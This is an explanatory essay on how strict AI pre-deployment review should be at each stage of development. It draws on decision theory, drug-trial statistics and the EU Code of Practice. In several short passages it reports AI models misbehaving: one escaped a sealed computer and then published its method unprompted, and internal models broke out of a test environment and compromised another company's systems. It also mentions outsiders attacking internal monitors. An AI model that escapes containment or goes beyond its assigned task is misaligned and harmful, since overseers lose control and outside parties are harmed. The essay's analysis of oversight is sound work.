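# How Strict AI Pre-Deployment Review Should Be at Each Stage of Development

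## What is reviewed, at which stages, and what makes a review strict

Pre-deployment review is any assessment that informs or decides whether an artificial intelligence (AI) system may move to its next stage. The company developing the system, an outside evaluator or a government can do the assessing. A frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) can be reviewed at several points, because it exists, and often does real work, well before the public can use it. Until recently, however, outsiders did little more than inspect models once, just before launch. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes a practice in which evaluators mostly test models through an external interface before deployment, without seeing the systems inside the company. People disagree about how demanding the review should be at each point, and whether it should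 begin leniently and tighten as release approaches.

A model's life divides into roughly seven stages.

| Stage | What exists to test | Who can come to harm | Who can review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | Forecasts, data and computing plans, security arrangements | Nobody yet, through this model | The developer; a government, if the developer informs it |
| Training run | Saved copies of the unfinished model | The public, if someone steals the model; the developer's own systems | Mostly the developer's staff |
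| Post-training | The base model, then versions with and without safeguards | The same people, plus anyone an insider targets | Staff; outside evaluators with early access |
| Internal deployment | A working model and logs of what it does | The developer's systems and future models; outsiders, through leaks, theft or misuse | Staff; in a few cases evaluators working inside the company |
| Limited release | The model in the hands of chosen users | Those users and the people who depend on them | Government testers, contracted evaluators, the users |
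| General release | The product with its final safeguards | Anyone | All of these, and then independent researchers and the public |
| Later modification | A changed model, or the same model with new tools | Anyone | The same wide group |

### One model, stage by stage

Claude Mythos Preview, a large language model that Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, is a useful case because the company published an unusually full account of its decisions. Most of the details below come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety document published with the announcement.

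Before training, reviewers have no model to test, so they must rely on the company's plans and forecasts. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?*, lists what any company already knows by then and could share with its government or the public. The list includes how much computing power the run will use, whether the training data contain biological sequences, how capable the company expects the model to be, how it will protect the computing cluster, and how many weeks evaluators will get. A reviewer can check these items against each other using scaling laws, the regular relationships between a model's capability and the computing power and data that go into it. A company that forecasts modest capability from an enormous computing budget would need to explain why. Caputo, Campos and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Tiers*, think such forecasts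 can support a preliminary risk classification, but add that newer "reasoning" models have made the upper limit of a model's capability harder to predict.

Training then produces checkpoints, saved copies that staff can test while the run continues. Later training and added tools can raise the model's capability, so checkpoint results do not establish its final level, but they show whether the forecast was reasonable. With Mythos Preview, early signs during training pointed to a very capable model, and Anthropic changed its later procedure because of them. Harm is already possible at this stage. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025), from METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, points out that someone can steal the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and that stopping the run does not remove this risk. Withdrawing a public product, by contrast,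 ends the misuse that came through it.

The first and largest phase of training produces a base model. Post-training turns this into an assistant and adds refusals and other safeguards. Several versions of the model exist at this stage, including a "helpful-only" version with no safeguards. Anthropic uses this version to measure raw capability, for instance in a trial of how much Mythos Preview helped people with virology protocols. A malicious insider would want this version, and Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, think its existence adds substantially to the potential for misuse.

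Internal deployment means using the model for real work inside the company. Delaney and colleagues report that OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for roughly six months before its launch. Anthropic made Mythos Preview available to its staff on 24 February 2026, six weeks before the announcement. Anthropic had previously let staff use a version as soon as the tests run during training looked acceptable. This time it added a 24-hour window in which only a small group could use the model, without agentic tools, the software that lets it take actions such as editing code by itself. A team from alignment, interpretability and security ran about a dozen light assessments in parallel. Research leadership reviewed the findings, and the company lifted the restrictions.

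The most worrying behaviour appeared afterwards, when the model was in use. Anthropic observed a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all with early versions. In one, a tester told the model to escape from a sealed computer and send a message. It did, and then posted details of its method on obscure public websites without being asked. Anthropic adjusted its training in response, so post-training and internal deployment overlapped. The boundary between them in the table is therefore partly a convention.

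*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports that far less is known about how companies decide on internal deployment than about external releases. Outsiders have begun to gain some access. In March 2026, one METR staff member spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that monitor Anthropic's internal agents, in what Charnock and colleagues call the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) records access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

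In April, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to a set of partners that maintain important software and restricted its use to cybersecurity. The model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers without human help, and Anthropic judged that broad access could speed up attacks. External testers included government bodies. Although few people would use the model, Anthropic assessed its alignment to the standard of a full public release. A limited release can be one step of a staged deployment, in which access widens group by group. It can also take place in a regulatory sandbox, where a firm tests a product under a regulator's supervision, often with some rules relaxed.

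Mythos Preview went no further, but later models of the same class were released to the public. In June, Anthropic (2026) released one model in two configurations, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for their September successors, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, describes two configurations with identical weights. Anyone can use Fable, which has extra safeguards against dangerous work in biology and cybersecurity, but only vetted users get direct access to Mythos. A developer can therefore apply different conditions to the same weights at the same time, depending on who is asking for access.

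A model can become more dangerous after release without any change to its weights, through new tools, more computation at answering time, or a newly discovered jailbreak (a way round the safeguards). Caputo and colleagues want regulators and companies to re-evaluate when that happens. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, warn that an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, and propose stating the conditions under which each finding holds.

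### Gates and trigger points

A gate is a point at which a system may not proceed until it has passed a review. Anthropic's 24-hour window was a gate because the system could not use agentic tools until it had been reviewed.

A trigger point is an event, set in advance, that makes a review due without necessarily stopping work. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code through which developers can comply with the EU's AI Act, uses trigger points during development. Developers who sign it define them by measures such as elapsed time, training compute or user access, and run light evaluations when they reach one. If the trigger is a doubling of compute, the developer has to run the evaluation but can continue training. A worrying result can lead to a broader assessment or to the full one. Trigger points are easy to confuse with gates in practice, but a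 company can schedule a review at every doubling of compute and still have only one gate.

### The parts of stringency

Stringency is how demanding a review is. It has several parts, and a regime can set each of them separately.

The risk bar is the highest probability of serious harm at which a system may still proceed. Caputo and colleagues illustrate it with a scheme that accepts a 1% chance of serious harm and refuses a 5% chance. Where to set the bar depends on how bad it would be to approve a harmful system compared with refusing a safe one. Because nobody can measure these probabilities precisely, Caputo and colleagues also recommend a safety buffer below each bar, wider where measurement is poor or the potential harm is severe.

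Checking effort is the time, money and access that go into finding out whether a system meets the bar. Anthropic's whole alignment assessment of Mythos Preview took many hundreds of hours of expert time, while the review window before internal use lasted a day. Access can matter as much as time. In the summer of 2026, METR and the research group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating how internal models had broken out of a test environment and compromised systems at another company, Hugging Face. According to Charnock and colleagues, the investigators could not query the model involved.

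Who does the checking is a separate matter from how much checking is done. Brundage and colleagues argue that outsiders are right to distrust companies "checking their own homework", given how that has gone in other industries. But more independent reviewers tend to have less access. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) sets out a scheme in which internal teams typically see everything, trusted third parties see part, and outside researchers see only a model's inputs and outputs. Embedded assessments try to avoid this trade-off by giving outsiders access like an employee's. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for audits and consider the top two infeasible for now. Auditors at the lowest level rely heavily on what the company tells them, while those at the highest could rule out serious deception by the company.

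When the evidence is inconclusive, the outcome of a review depends on who bears the burden of proof. The system passes if the reviewer must show that it is dangerous, and is held back if the developer must show that it is safe. The Responsible Scaling Policy that Anthropic (2023) introduced, and has revised many times, has placed the burden on both sides. As the policy stood in early February 2026, Anthropic needed an "affirmative case" explaining how it had dealt with the risk of a model pursuing its own goals only if the model crossed a threshold for automating AI research. Anthropic then found that it was getting harder to confidently rule out that a model had crossed the threshold, and that the judgment was more subjective than it liked. It concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 fell short of the threshold, but published a report on the model's sabotage risk anyway.

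Finally, a review's strictness depends on what happens when a model fails it. A bad result might stop the project, send the model back for more safeguards and another test, go to the board, or merely appear in a published document. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, describes a review with a weak consequence. Under the 2026 version of the policy, Anthropic can signal in its risk reports that it considers the risk from the whole industry unacceptably high and still decide to proceed, though some such decisions need approval from both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body.

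The 24-hour window was lenient in some respects and strict in another, so neither label describes it well. It was lenient on effort and independence, because it took little work and the reviewers were employees. Anthropic itself calls it a "coarse go/no-go check". But it was strict on consequence, because a no-go would have kept the model out of the company's agentic tools.

### Two kinds of error

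A review can make two kinds of error: letting a harmful system proceed (a false approval) or holding back a safe one (a false rejection). With the same checking effort, a stricter risk bar usually means fewer false approvals and more false rejections. Better checking can reduce both, but it takes more time and money.

Whether Anthropic's window produced a false approval depends on the standard used. The model passed and then caused dozens of significant incidents, and the company admits it had not known the level of risk when it first deployed the early versions. It also judges that the risk was "ultimately manageable". By that standard, the approval was right but the evidence behind it was poor. That seems a fair reading, though the company is judging its own decision.

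False rejections are harder to count because a withheld model produces no incidents to record. Caputo and colleagues accept that the benefits lost by withholding a system should count, but they recommend that risk managers focus on harm for now, since those benefits are diffuse and nobody can yet compare them well with the risks. Governments face a related problem when they write the rules. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls it the "evidence dilemma". Acting too early can entrench ineffective measures, while waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed to serious harm.

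### Three schedules

Review can tighten toward release, with light checks during development and the full assessment before the system reaches the market. This is because exposure (how many people, systems and resources a model can affect) grows toward general release, and because reviewers can then test a finished product instead of relying on a forecast.

Review can instead be equally strict at every stage, with the same requirements each time. The argument for this starts from an observation in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) that risk-relevant properties are not confined to discrete stages, so a dangerous system can pass whichever review is lenient.

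Review can also be strict from the start, with the heaviest demands before training or before the first internal use, and later reviews building on the earlier findings. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) outlines one way to get there. Companies would first notify the government of planned frontier training runs, later complete a risk assessment before each run, and eventually might need a regulator's approval for particular runs. The argument for early review is that a model can be stolen, misused by insiders or cause damage by itself as soon as it exists, and a review just before release is too late to prevent this.

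## How the cost of mistakes sets the bar at each gate

The choice between these schedules depends largely on how serious a mistake would be at each gate. Decision theory gives a rule for setting the bar at a single gate, and comparing the results across gates shows when it makes sense to be lenient early.

Suppose a system is either safe or harmful, and the reviewer puts the probability that it is harmful at p. Letting it proceed brings a benefit B if it is safe, including whatever people would learn from using it, and a loss L if it is harmful. Holding it back brings neither, so it counts as zero. The expected value of proceeding is (1 − p)B − pL, which is positive when

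p < B / (B + L).

The right-hand side is the risk bar. *Research and the Approval Process* (Henry and Ottaviani, 2019) uses the same rule in a model of drug approval, but states it in terms of the probability that the product is good. The paper calls the point of indifference the "myopic cutoff" because that cutoff applies when the regulator must decide without waiting for more evidence.

The bar depends only on the ratio of L to B. If the loss is four times the benefit, the bar is one in five, and doubling both doesn't change it. The numbers in this table are invented, and their units don't matter.

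| Gate | Benefit if safe (B) | Loss if harmful (L) | L divided by B | Risk bar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal testing | 10 | 40 | 4 | 0.2 |
| Limited release | 20 | 980 | 49 | 0.02 |
| General release | 100 | 99,900 | 999 | 0.001 |
| Internal testing, larger loss | 10 | 9,990 | 999 | 0.001 |

In the first three rows, the bar becomes 200 times stricter between internal testing and general release because the benefit grows tenfold while the loss grows about 2,500-fold. A model with a 1% chance of being harmful would pass the first two gates and fail the third. This is the basic case for making review stricter closer to release, and it assumes that the loss grows faster than the benefit as exposure increases.

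The last row drops that assumption and sets the internal loss at 9,990, for a case where a thief could copy the model during internal testing or the model could do serious damage from inside the company. The first bar is then 0.001, the same as the unchanged bar for general release, so there is no longer a case for early leniency. The model with a 1% chance of being harmful now fails at the first gate, because the expected value of proceeding there has fallen from about +9.5 to about −90.

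In this row, the internal loss and the internal benefit are each a tenth as large as those from general release, so the bars match. A defender of lenient early review therefore has to show that the internal loss is small compared with the benefit of internal testing, not just smaller than the public loss. The incidents during internal use of Mythos Preview suggest that the internal loss is more than trivial, but they are far from enough to establish a figure like 9,990.

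In practice, the probability p can differ between gates, since a version without safeguards may be much more likely to cause harm than the finished product. A company can also learn a lot from internal testing precisely when the system turns out to be harmful. The value of those lessons should be subtracted from L, which makes the early bar somewhat less strict.

### How much checking is worth doing

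Further testing is worthwhile when the expected loss it avoids exceeds the combined cost of the test and the delay. The risk bar does not determine how thorough a review should be.

A model with a 0.05% chance of being harmful is at half the bar for general release, and releasing it carries an expected loss of about 50. A test that catches 80% of harmful models and never fails a safe one would avoid about 40 of that loss, so it is worth running if the combined loss from testing and delay is less than 40. If the test also wrongly fails a tenth of safe models, the forgone benefits are about 10, and the test is worth at most about 30.

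If the loss at the internal testing gate is 40, the original test would avoid an expected loss of only 0.016 on the same model, so almost no test would be worth running. If the loss is 9,990, the test would avoid about 4, a tenth of the figure for general release, even though the two gates now share the same risk bar. The bar depends on the ratio of loss to benefit, while the amount of checking worth doing depends on the absolute size of the loss. A regulator could therefore consistently demand the same risk bar at both gates and still spend ten times as much on checking before general release.

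A test is also worth nothing if no result could change the decision. Suppose the chance of harm before general release is 1%, ten times the bar. Passing the test that catches 80% of harmful models lowers that chance to about 0.2%, which is still twice the bar, so the reviewer should hold the model back whatever the result. Passing a test that catches 95% would lower the chance to about 0.05%, and running that test would be worth about 49. Light checks can therefore be useless at a gate with a strict bar, unless there was already good reason to think the model safe.

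If testing can continue for as long as it is worth the cost, the reviewer should approve once the evidence is favourable enough, reject once it is unfavourable enough, and keep testing in between. The statistician Abraham Wald found this solution in the 1940s, and Henry and Ottaviani use it as their benchmark. When further testing costs little, the approval point is stricter than B/(B + L), because a system exactly at that bar has an expected value of zero and the reviewer gives up nothing by waiting to learn more. B/(B + L) is therefore the loosest bar a reviewer should accept, and it applies when more testing is no longer worth its cost.

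### Drug approval with the costs written in

Drug regulators have decades of experience with both kinds of error, approving harmful drugs and delaying useful ones. *Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas* (Carpenter and Ting, 2007) cites an epidemiologist at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) who linked the painkiller Vioxx to between 27,000 and 55,000 deaths from 1999 to 2003. It also cites a critic's estimate that the late arrival of alprenolol, a heart drug, led to more than 10,000 American deaths a year, but notes that this estimate had no rigorous statistical method behind it.

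Designers of drug trials conventionally allow an ineffective drug at most a 2.5% chance of passing, whatever the disease. *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019) instead calculates the rate that would minimise expected harm to patients. For pancreatic cancer, which had no effective existing therapy, the optimal rate was 23.9% to 27.8%, around ten times the standard. For prostate cancer it was 1.2% to 1.5%, so the standard is too permissive there.

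Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) show how the calculation works in an earlier version, *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* They assume that a drug is equally likely to be effective or to be ineffective with side effects. The harm per patient from rejecting an effective drug is the severity of the disease, which they estimate from deaths and years lived with disability. The harm from approving an ineffective drug is the average burden of side effects from medical treatment, which they put at 0.07 for every disease, on the same scale as severity. They then choose the size of the trial and its pass mark together. They also count the harm to patients who take an ineffective drug during the trial and to everyone who waits for an effective one while the trial runs.

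| Disease | Severity | Best false-approval rate | Patients in each half of the trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 27.9% | 1,027 |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 16.6% | 1,300 |
| Alzheimer's disease | 0.18 | 5.1% | 1,845 |
| Ischaemic heart disease | 0.12 | 3.3% | 2,028 |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 1.2% | 2,414 |

These percentages are false-approval rates, the chance that an ineffective drug is approved, whereas a risk bar applies to the chance that a drug is ineffective given the evidence about it. With the weights above, the one-gate formula, B/(B + L), gives risk bars of about 0.91 for pancreatic cancer and 0.42 for prostate cancer. A regulator minimising expected harm would therefore approve a pancreatic cancer drug unless it was more than about 91% likely to be ineffective. The bar is this high because, in the model, a patient loses ten times as much from missing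 an effective drug as from taking an ineffective one.

Montazerhodjat and Lo also find that the bar and the amount of checking depend on different things. The best false-approval rate depends mainly on the severity of the disease, and barely changes with the number of patients once there are more than about 200,000. For a given severity, the best trial size grows with the number of patients, because a mistake affects more people.

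The exact figures depend on the even odds and the single value of 0.07, and a drug with unusually dangerous side effects would need a stricter standard. Even with different figures, though, it seems that one error rate for every disease cannot minimise harm when the consequences of errors differ this much. The same applies to an AI review regime that sets a gate's pass mark regardless of how much harm a wrong decision there would do.

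### Permission to continue and permission to release

Early results from a drug trial can be good enough to justify continuing the trial but too weak to justify selling the drug. Approval requires stronger evidence because it exposes every future patient to the drug, while continuing the trial exposes the participants for a few more months. Likewise, an AI developer can have good reason to continue a training run on evidence that would be far too weak to justify a release.

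Trial statisticians have worked out what this separation requires when someone looks at the data repeatedly. The University of Washington's *Interim Monitoring* (2023), a set of lecture slides, starts with a trial of whether the drug AZT would stop mothers passing HIV to their infants. The researchers planned for 636 mother-infant pairs. After 363 births, 13 infants in the AZT group had HIV, compared with 40 in the placebo group. A monitoring committee, normally three to nine outside experts, has to judge whether such a gap could be due to chance. It typically meets once or twice a year, withholds the results from the people running the trial, and recommends whether to continue.

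Researchers usually judge a result by its z-value, which measures how far the result is from "no effect" in units of its expected random variation. If they check the data once, an ineffective drug will produce a z-value beyond 1.96 in either direction about 5% of the time. Each extra check is another chance for random variation to push the result past that threshold. With three equally spaced checks at the same threshold, the overall false positive rate is 10.7%. With ten it is 19.3%, and with unlimited checks an ineffective drug is certain to pass the threshold eventually.

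To keep the overall rate at 5%, statisticians raise the thresholds. These are the values for three equally spaced looks:

| Rule | First look | Second look | Third look | Overall error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 1.96 | 1.96 | 1.96 | 10.7% |
| Pocock | 2.29 | 2.29 | 2.29 | 5% |
| O'Brien–Fleming | 3.47 | 2.45 | 2.00 | 5% |

Pocock's rule uses the same threshold at every look. The textbook chapter *Sequential Analysis* calculates that this allows an error rate of 0.0221 each time, instead of 0.05. The O'Brien–Fleming rule sets a much stricter threshold at first, then relaxes it until the final one is close to the ordinary 1.96. It does this by requiring the same running total of evidence at every look. A drug's accumulated lead over the placebo must be as large after a third of the data as it would have to be at the end, which is hard to achieve with a third of the patients.

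According to the University of Washington slides, Pocock recommends against his own procedure. Its final threshold is needlessly high, so the trial needs more patients to detect a real effect. Another practical reason for caution at the start is that the staff may not yet understand the protocol. The AZT result had a z-value of 4.03, above every threshold in the table.

Looks need not be evenly spaced. In 1983, the statisticians Lan and DeMets proposed fixing in advance how much of the permitted error a trial may have used up by the time it has collected a given amount of data. In an example from the same slides, researchers plan to continue until 200 deaths have occurred, and they also look after 58 and 110. A version of the O'Brien–Fleming rule sets the thresholds for the three looks at 4.00, 2.81 and 1.97. A similar method would suit AI reviews with trigger points, because a trigger such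 as a doubling of compute does not produce evenly spaced looks.

Limited early evidence therefore calls for a higher bar for early release. Lenient early review is defensible if it only decides whether development may continue. It is much harder to defend if a developer can release a model early after a light check, and worse if the developer can repeat that check at every checkpoint until the model passes.

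Repeated attempts also raise the chance of passing by luck in AI review, but the particular z-values do not carry over. They depend on each look adding data about an unchanged drug, whereas a model in training changes between looks, so reviewers cannot simply pool the results.

These boundaries are in some tension with the risk-bar formula. The formula is Bayesian, so it uses the probability that the system is harmful, given everything known about it. The boundaries limit how often a procedure would approve a drug over many trials of ineffective drugs. Regulators are beginning to combine the approaches. Draft FDA guidance allows researchers to use Bayesian calculations to decide when to take an interim look at a trial's data and how to adapt the trial afterwards. But the first design approach in the guidance is still to calibrate the Bayesian analysis to the conventional false-approval rate.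 *FDA guidance on Bayesian clinical trials* (2026), a commentary on the draft, points this out with some disappointment.

### When the applicant does the testing

So far we have assumed that the reviewer decides how much testing to do. In drug approval, the company runs the trials, pays for most of them and can stop at any time. Much the same is true of frontier AI. Economists have modelled how a regulator should set its bar under these conditions, and their results suggest that a stricter bar is not always safer.

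In Henry and Ottaviani's model, the company gains from approval whether or not the product is good, and the regulator gains only if it is good. Research results are public. A higher approval standard makes success less likely, so the company abandons research sooner when results disappoint. A regulator that can always ask for more evidence ends up setting a very demanding standard, and the company gives up early. Both do better if the regulator commits in advance to a standard somewhat below this level, though still above the myopic cutoff. In a model of conditional drug approval, Xu, Lopomo and colleagues use "leniency" for a similar commitment to a final threshold lower than the one the regulator would later choose.

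Henry and Ottaviani find that when research is costly or delay is harmful, society can be better off with a weaker regulator that cannot demand more research. The company then tests for longer after bad news and brings good products to market sooner. But their measure of social welfare includes the company's profit, and the result depends on harm being bounded and the regulator weighing it correctly.

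*Experimentation and Approval Mechanisms* (McClellan, 2022) models a regulator that can change its approval threshold in response to the results. A regulator that ran the tests itself would keep the threshold fixed. When the company runs them, the best threshold stays fixed until the evidence becomes so bad that the company would otherwise quit. The regulator then lowers it just enough to keep the company testing. The threshold stays at that level if the evidence recovers, and falls again only when the evidence reaches a new low. For a product with steadily good results, it never moves. If the evidence falls below a certain point, the regulator lets the company give up.

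Allowing a second trial can lower the overall bar for approval, even if both trials have the same pass mark. Suppose a company needs a running total of +10 to win approval and would abandon the drug at −6. If the regulator instead allows a second trial at that point, and again requires a gain of 10, the company wins approval with a total of only +4 across all the evidence. An AI developer that fails an evaluation and passes a retake at the same mark has received the same concession, unless the reviewer counts both results or the developer has fixed the problem.

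In McClellan's model, this concession makes products that took a long time to win approval more likely to be bad than products that won it quickly. The regulator accepts this because it would otherwise lose some good products altogether.

The bar does start low and then rise in one version of the model, where the company initially knows more about its product than the regulator does. The regulator can offer a fast track with a low initial threshold to companies that report high confidence. If a company's results reach a failure point, it leaves the fast track and its threshold jumps. The prospect of this jump discourages companies with doubtful products from pretending to be confident. The bar rises here because of bad evidence, not because release is approaching, so a product with good results never faces the higher standard.

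Carpenter and Ting model a company that knows more than the regulator about its product and can submit it, abandon it or run another public experiment. The regulator can deter the worst submissions but has trouble screening out products just below its standard. After short testing, false approvals are more common for companies with low testing costs, which tend to be large, but the pattern reverses after long testing. One reason is that the regulator takes a small company's persistence through expensive tests as a sign of quality and becomes readier to approve its product. A large company can keep testing cheaply, so the regulator reads its failure to submit earlier as a bad sign.

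They then compared these predictions with FDA decisions on new drugs over about 25 years. Two measures of false approval consistently supported the surprising prediction that, under some conditions, larger companies' products produce fewer errors. The data are observational, and they restricted the sample step by step to match the model's conditions, so this evidence is only suggestive. It does mean that a long testing record is not reassuring in itself.

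These models assume that the regulator can see the tests, which may limit how far they apply to AI. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, point out that the existence of a drug trial is highly visible, partly because the drug must have an official investigational status before anyone tests it in people. An AI company can run an evaluation a hundred times without an outsider knowing. Henry and Ottaviani note that their results would still hold if the company saw the findings first and could disclose them verifiably, but only if the regulator knew how long the research had lasted. An AI regulator that wanted to use these models would therefore need something like advance registration of evaluations, so that companies could not report only the favourable ones.

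The argument for a falling threshold also depends on the company being willing to abandon its product. A drug company may well drop a marginal drug when another trial would cost too much. An AI company that has already paid for a large training run, and whose competitors are about to release their own models, is probably less likely to abandon its model because a reviewer wants another month of tests. If the company is unlikely to give up, the regulator gains little by lowering the threshold.

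Finally, testing in these models takes time and money but harms nobody outside the company. The models therefore show how to set the bar for release, but they don't justify a lenient bar at a gate where the testing itself could cause a large loss.

### Where the formula fails

To apply the rule p < B/(B + L), a reviewer must know p at least roughly. This is often feasible for drugs. Regulators know from long experience that many drugs strain the liver, for instance, and they have measurements and statistical models for that risk. Carpenter and Ezell argue that frontier AI involves "deep ambiguity", where reviewers cannot attach reliable probabilities to the harms. *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, an earlier draft by Carpenter (2024), suggests that imagining scenarios may then be at least as important as assigning probabilities to them. A reviewer can calculate a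 precise p for the harms on a list and still miss a harm that isn't on it.

If the reviewer can at least give a range for p, they can use other decision rules, such as minimising maximum regret, the largest shortfall from the best choice one could have made with full knowledge. *Probabilistic Prediction for Binary Treatment Choice* (Manski, 2022) evaluates medical decisions this way. At a single gate, the rule means comparing the midpoint of the range with the risk bar. Suppose the chance of harm is between 0 and 30%. The midpoint of 15% is below the 20% bar for internal testing in the first row of the invented example, so testing can go ahead. For general release, a range of 0 to 1% has a midpoint of 0.5%, five times the bar, so the reviewer should hold the model back even though the true risk might be zero. Uncertainty is therefore a much bigger obstacle at a gate with a strict bar. Caputo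 and colleagues' safety buffer serves a similar purpose with less arithmetic.

The formula also treats approval and refusal as equally final. A reviewer who holds a model back this month can approve it next month, but may not be able to undo an approval. The formula gives no weight to this advantage of waiting. *Regulation with Experimentation*, by Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani, models a process in which learning continues after approval and the product leaves the market if enough bad news arrives. When withdrawal works, L includes only the damage done before it. In the invented example, a withdrawal that prevented 90% of the loss from general release would raise the bar from 0.1% to about 1%. Nobody can withdraw published or stolen model weights, so raising the bar is not justified in those cases.

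The formula is also hard to use when the possible loss is very large and permanent. With a benefit of 100 and a loss of a billion, the bar is about one in ten million, and no existing evaluation can show that a model's risk is that low. A reviewer who applied the formula literally would therefore reject almost every release. In practice, the reviewer is likely to choose a smaller L that gives a more workable answer, and the calculation then no longer guides the decision.

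The last difficulty is that the people who benefit from an AI system and the people it harms can be different. In the FDA analysis, the people a drug might help and the people it might harm are mostly the same patients, so it is reasonable to weigh the harm from one kind of mistake against the harm from the other. Carpenter and Ezell list the possibility that risks spread beyond the user as one of the ways AI fits drug-style approval badly.

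A company that decides by its own gains and losses will use the wrong bar. Suppose it receives 30 of the 100 units of benefit from general release and would bear 300 of the 99,900 units of loss. Its private bar is 30/330, or about 9%, which is roughly 90 times looser than society's bar. Liability can narrow this gap by making the company pay for more of the harm, if the company can afford to pay and someone can trace the harm to its model.

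Even a regulator that counts every gain and loss is adding up benefits to some people and harms to others. For someone who gets nothing from the system, B is zero, so any risk would be too high. Applying that standard to each person separately would rule out most technologies. A regulator therefore has to decide how much risk it may impose on people who gain nothing, perhaps by capping the risk to any individual or requiring compensation. It cannot derive that limit from the totals of B and L.

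## Light checks during development and a full assessment before market: the European model

The European Union has adopted the schedule in which checks get stricter as a model nears release. Its AI Act, passed in 2024, requires companies that offer the most advanced models in the EU to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, which are large-scale harms such as help with biological weapons or a model acting outside human control. The details are in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025. A company that doesn't sign the Code has to show in some other way that it complies with the Act. Measure 1.2 of the Code's *Safety & Security Chapter* sets the order of the checks.

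### What Measure 1.2 requires

A signatory has to assess a model's risks throughout its life, beginning during development. At trigger points it runs "lighter-touch" evaluations, which can be fully automated. The company can define its triggers by time, training compute, user access, development stage, inference compute (the computation a model uses when answering) or affordances, such as the tools a model can use. It has to describe and justify its choice of triggers in a written Framework. Within five business days of approving the Framework, it must give an unredacted copy to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

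Worrying results from light checks can lead to a broader or full assessment, and so can serious incidents or monitoring of a model already on sale. The Code sets no score at which escalation becomes compulsory.

The full process is due at least before the company places the model on the market, and has four steps:

1. Identify the systemic risks. Four are always on the list: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. The company adds any others it finds and writes scenarios for how each could lead to harm.
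2. Analyse each risk, using model evaluations and outside information such as incident records, and estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be.
3. Decide whether each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable. The company normally does this by comparing the model with capability tiers it has defined in advance, and it has to include a safety margin.
4. If the risk is not acceptable, add safeguards or better security and start again from the first step.

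The company need not repeat any part of an earlier assessment that still holds. The two levels of review otherwise differ a lot.

| | Light check at a trigger point | Full assessment before market |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of evaluations | The company decides | Rigorous enough for others to reproduce |
| Effort to bring out the model's full capability | The company decides | At least what a relevant attacker could manage |
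| Time | The company decides | At least 20 business days for most evaluations |
| Outside evaluators | Optional | Compulsory, with two exceptions |
| Report to the AI Office | None at the time | A Model Report by the day of release |

The rule on outside evaluators has two exceptions. The first applies when the company has searched early and found nobody qualified. The second covers models that are "similarly safe or safer" compared with an earlier one, which go through a lighter process.

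The Code requires less effort and independence in checks during development, but it does not formally relax the risk bar. Measure 4.2 allows a signatory to continue developing, selling or using a model only if its risks are acceptable. This fits the earlier finding that two gates can share a bar and still warrant very different amounts of checking. But in practice, a company in the middle of a training run usually has only the light checks to judge whether the model meets the bar, so the bar has little effect if those checks are poor.

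The company decides whether to release its model and does not need the AI Office's approval, though the government can intervene afterwards. The Office receives the Model Report by release day, or up to 15 business days later if it considers the company to be acting in good faith and has an interim report. The Act's regulatory sandboxes are a separate arrangement.

### Following one model through the triggers

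METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a template for companies writing their own Framework. METR does not present it as ideal, but it is specific enough to show how the schedule could work. The example company runs light evaluations:

- at each doubling of effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for improvements in algorithms
- after each post-training phase
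- before giving new teams access to the model
- before giving the model new tools or other abilities
- before using the model to run significant internal operations
- when the model shows new capabilities on benchmarks.

At each of these points, the company works out which risk tier the model has reached. In the template, a model reaches the cyber tier when it succeeds half the time at hacking challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. Before developing such a model, the company needs security that would stop most malicious attackers from stealing the weights. Before releasing it, the company needs identity checks for users who want advanced cyber capabilities, monitoring for misuse, and training and filters that block harmful answers.

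METR wrote this in August 2025, and the strongest models of late 2026 are probably far beyond the eight-hour tier, but it remains a useful example for a smaller developer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that such a company's previous model could solve two-hour challenges half the time on a light automated test. In the full assessment, where specialists spent weeks improving the prompts and tools, the model could solve challenges a third longer, at 2 hours 40 minutes, half the time. The company therefore treats a score of six hours on the light test as a sign that its next model may have reached the eight-hour tier. It counts the previous model's effective compute as one unit and plans to use eight units for the next model.

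| Trigger | Light score (hours) | What the company does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 unit of effective compute | 2.0 | Continues training |
| 2 units | 2.7 | Continues training |
| 4 units | 3.7 | Continues, and forecasts about 5 hours at 8 units |
| 8 units, the end of the main run | 5.0 | Begins post-training |
| End of first post-training phase | 5.8 | Continues |
| Before a second research team gets access | 5.8 (same version) | Grants access |
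| End of second post-training phase | 7.0 | Escalates |
| Before the model gets internet access | Not run | Waits for the fuller evaluation |

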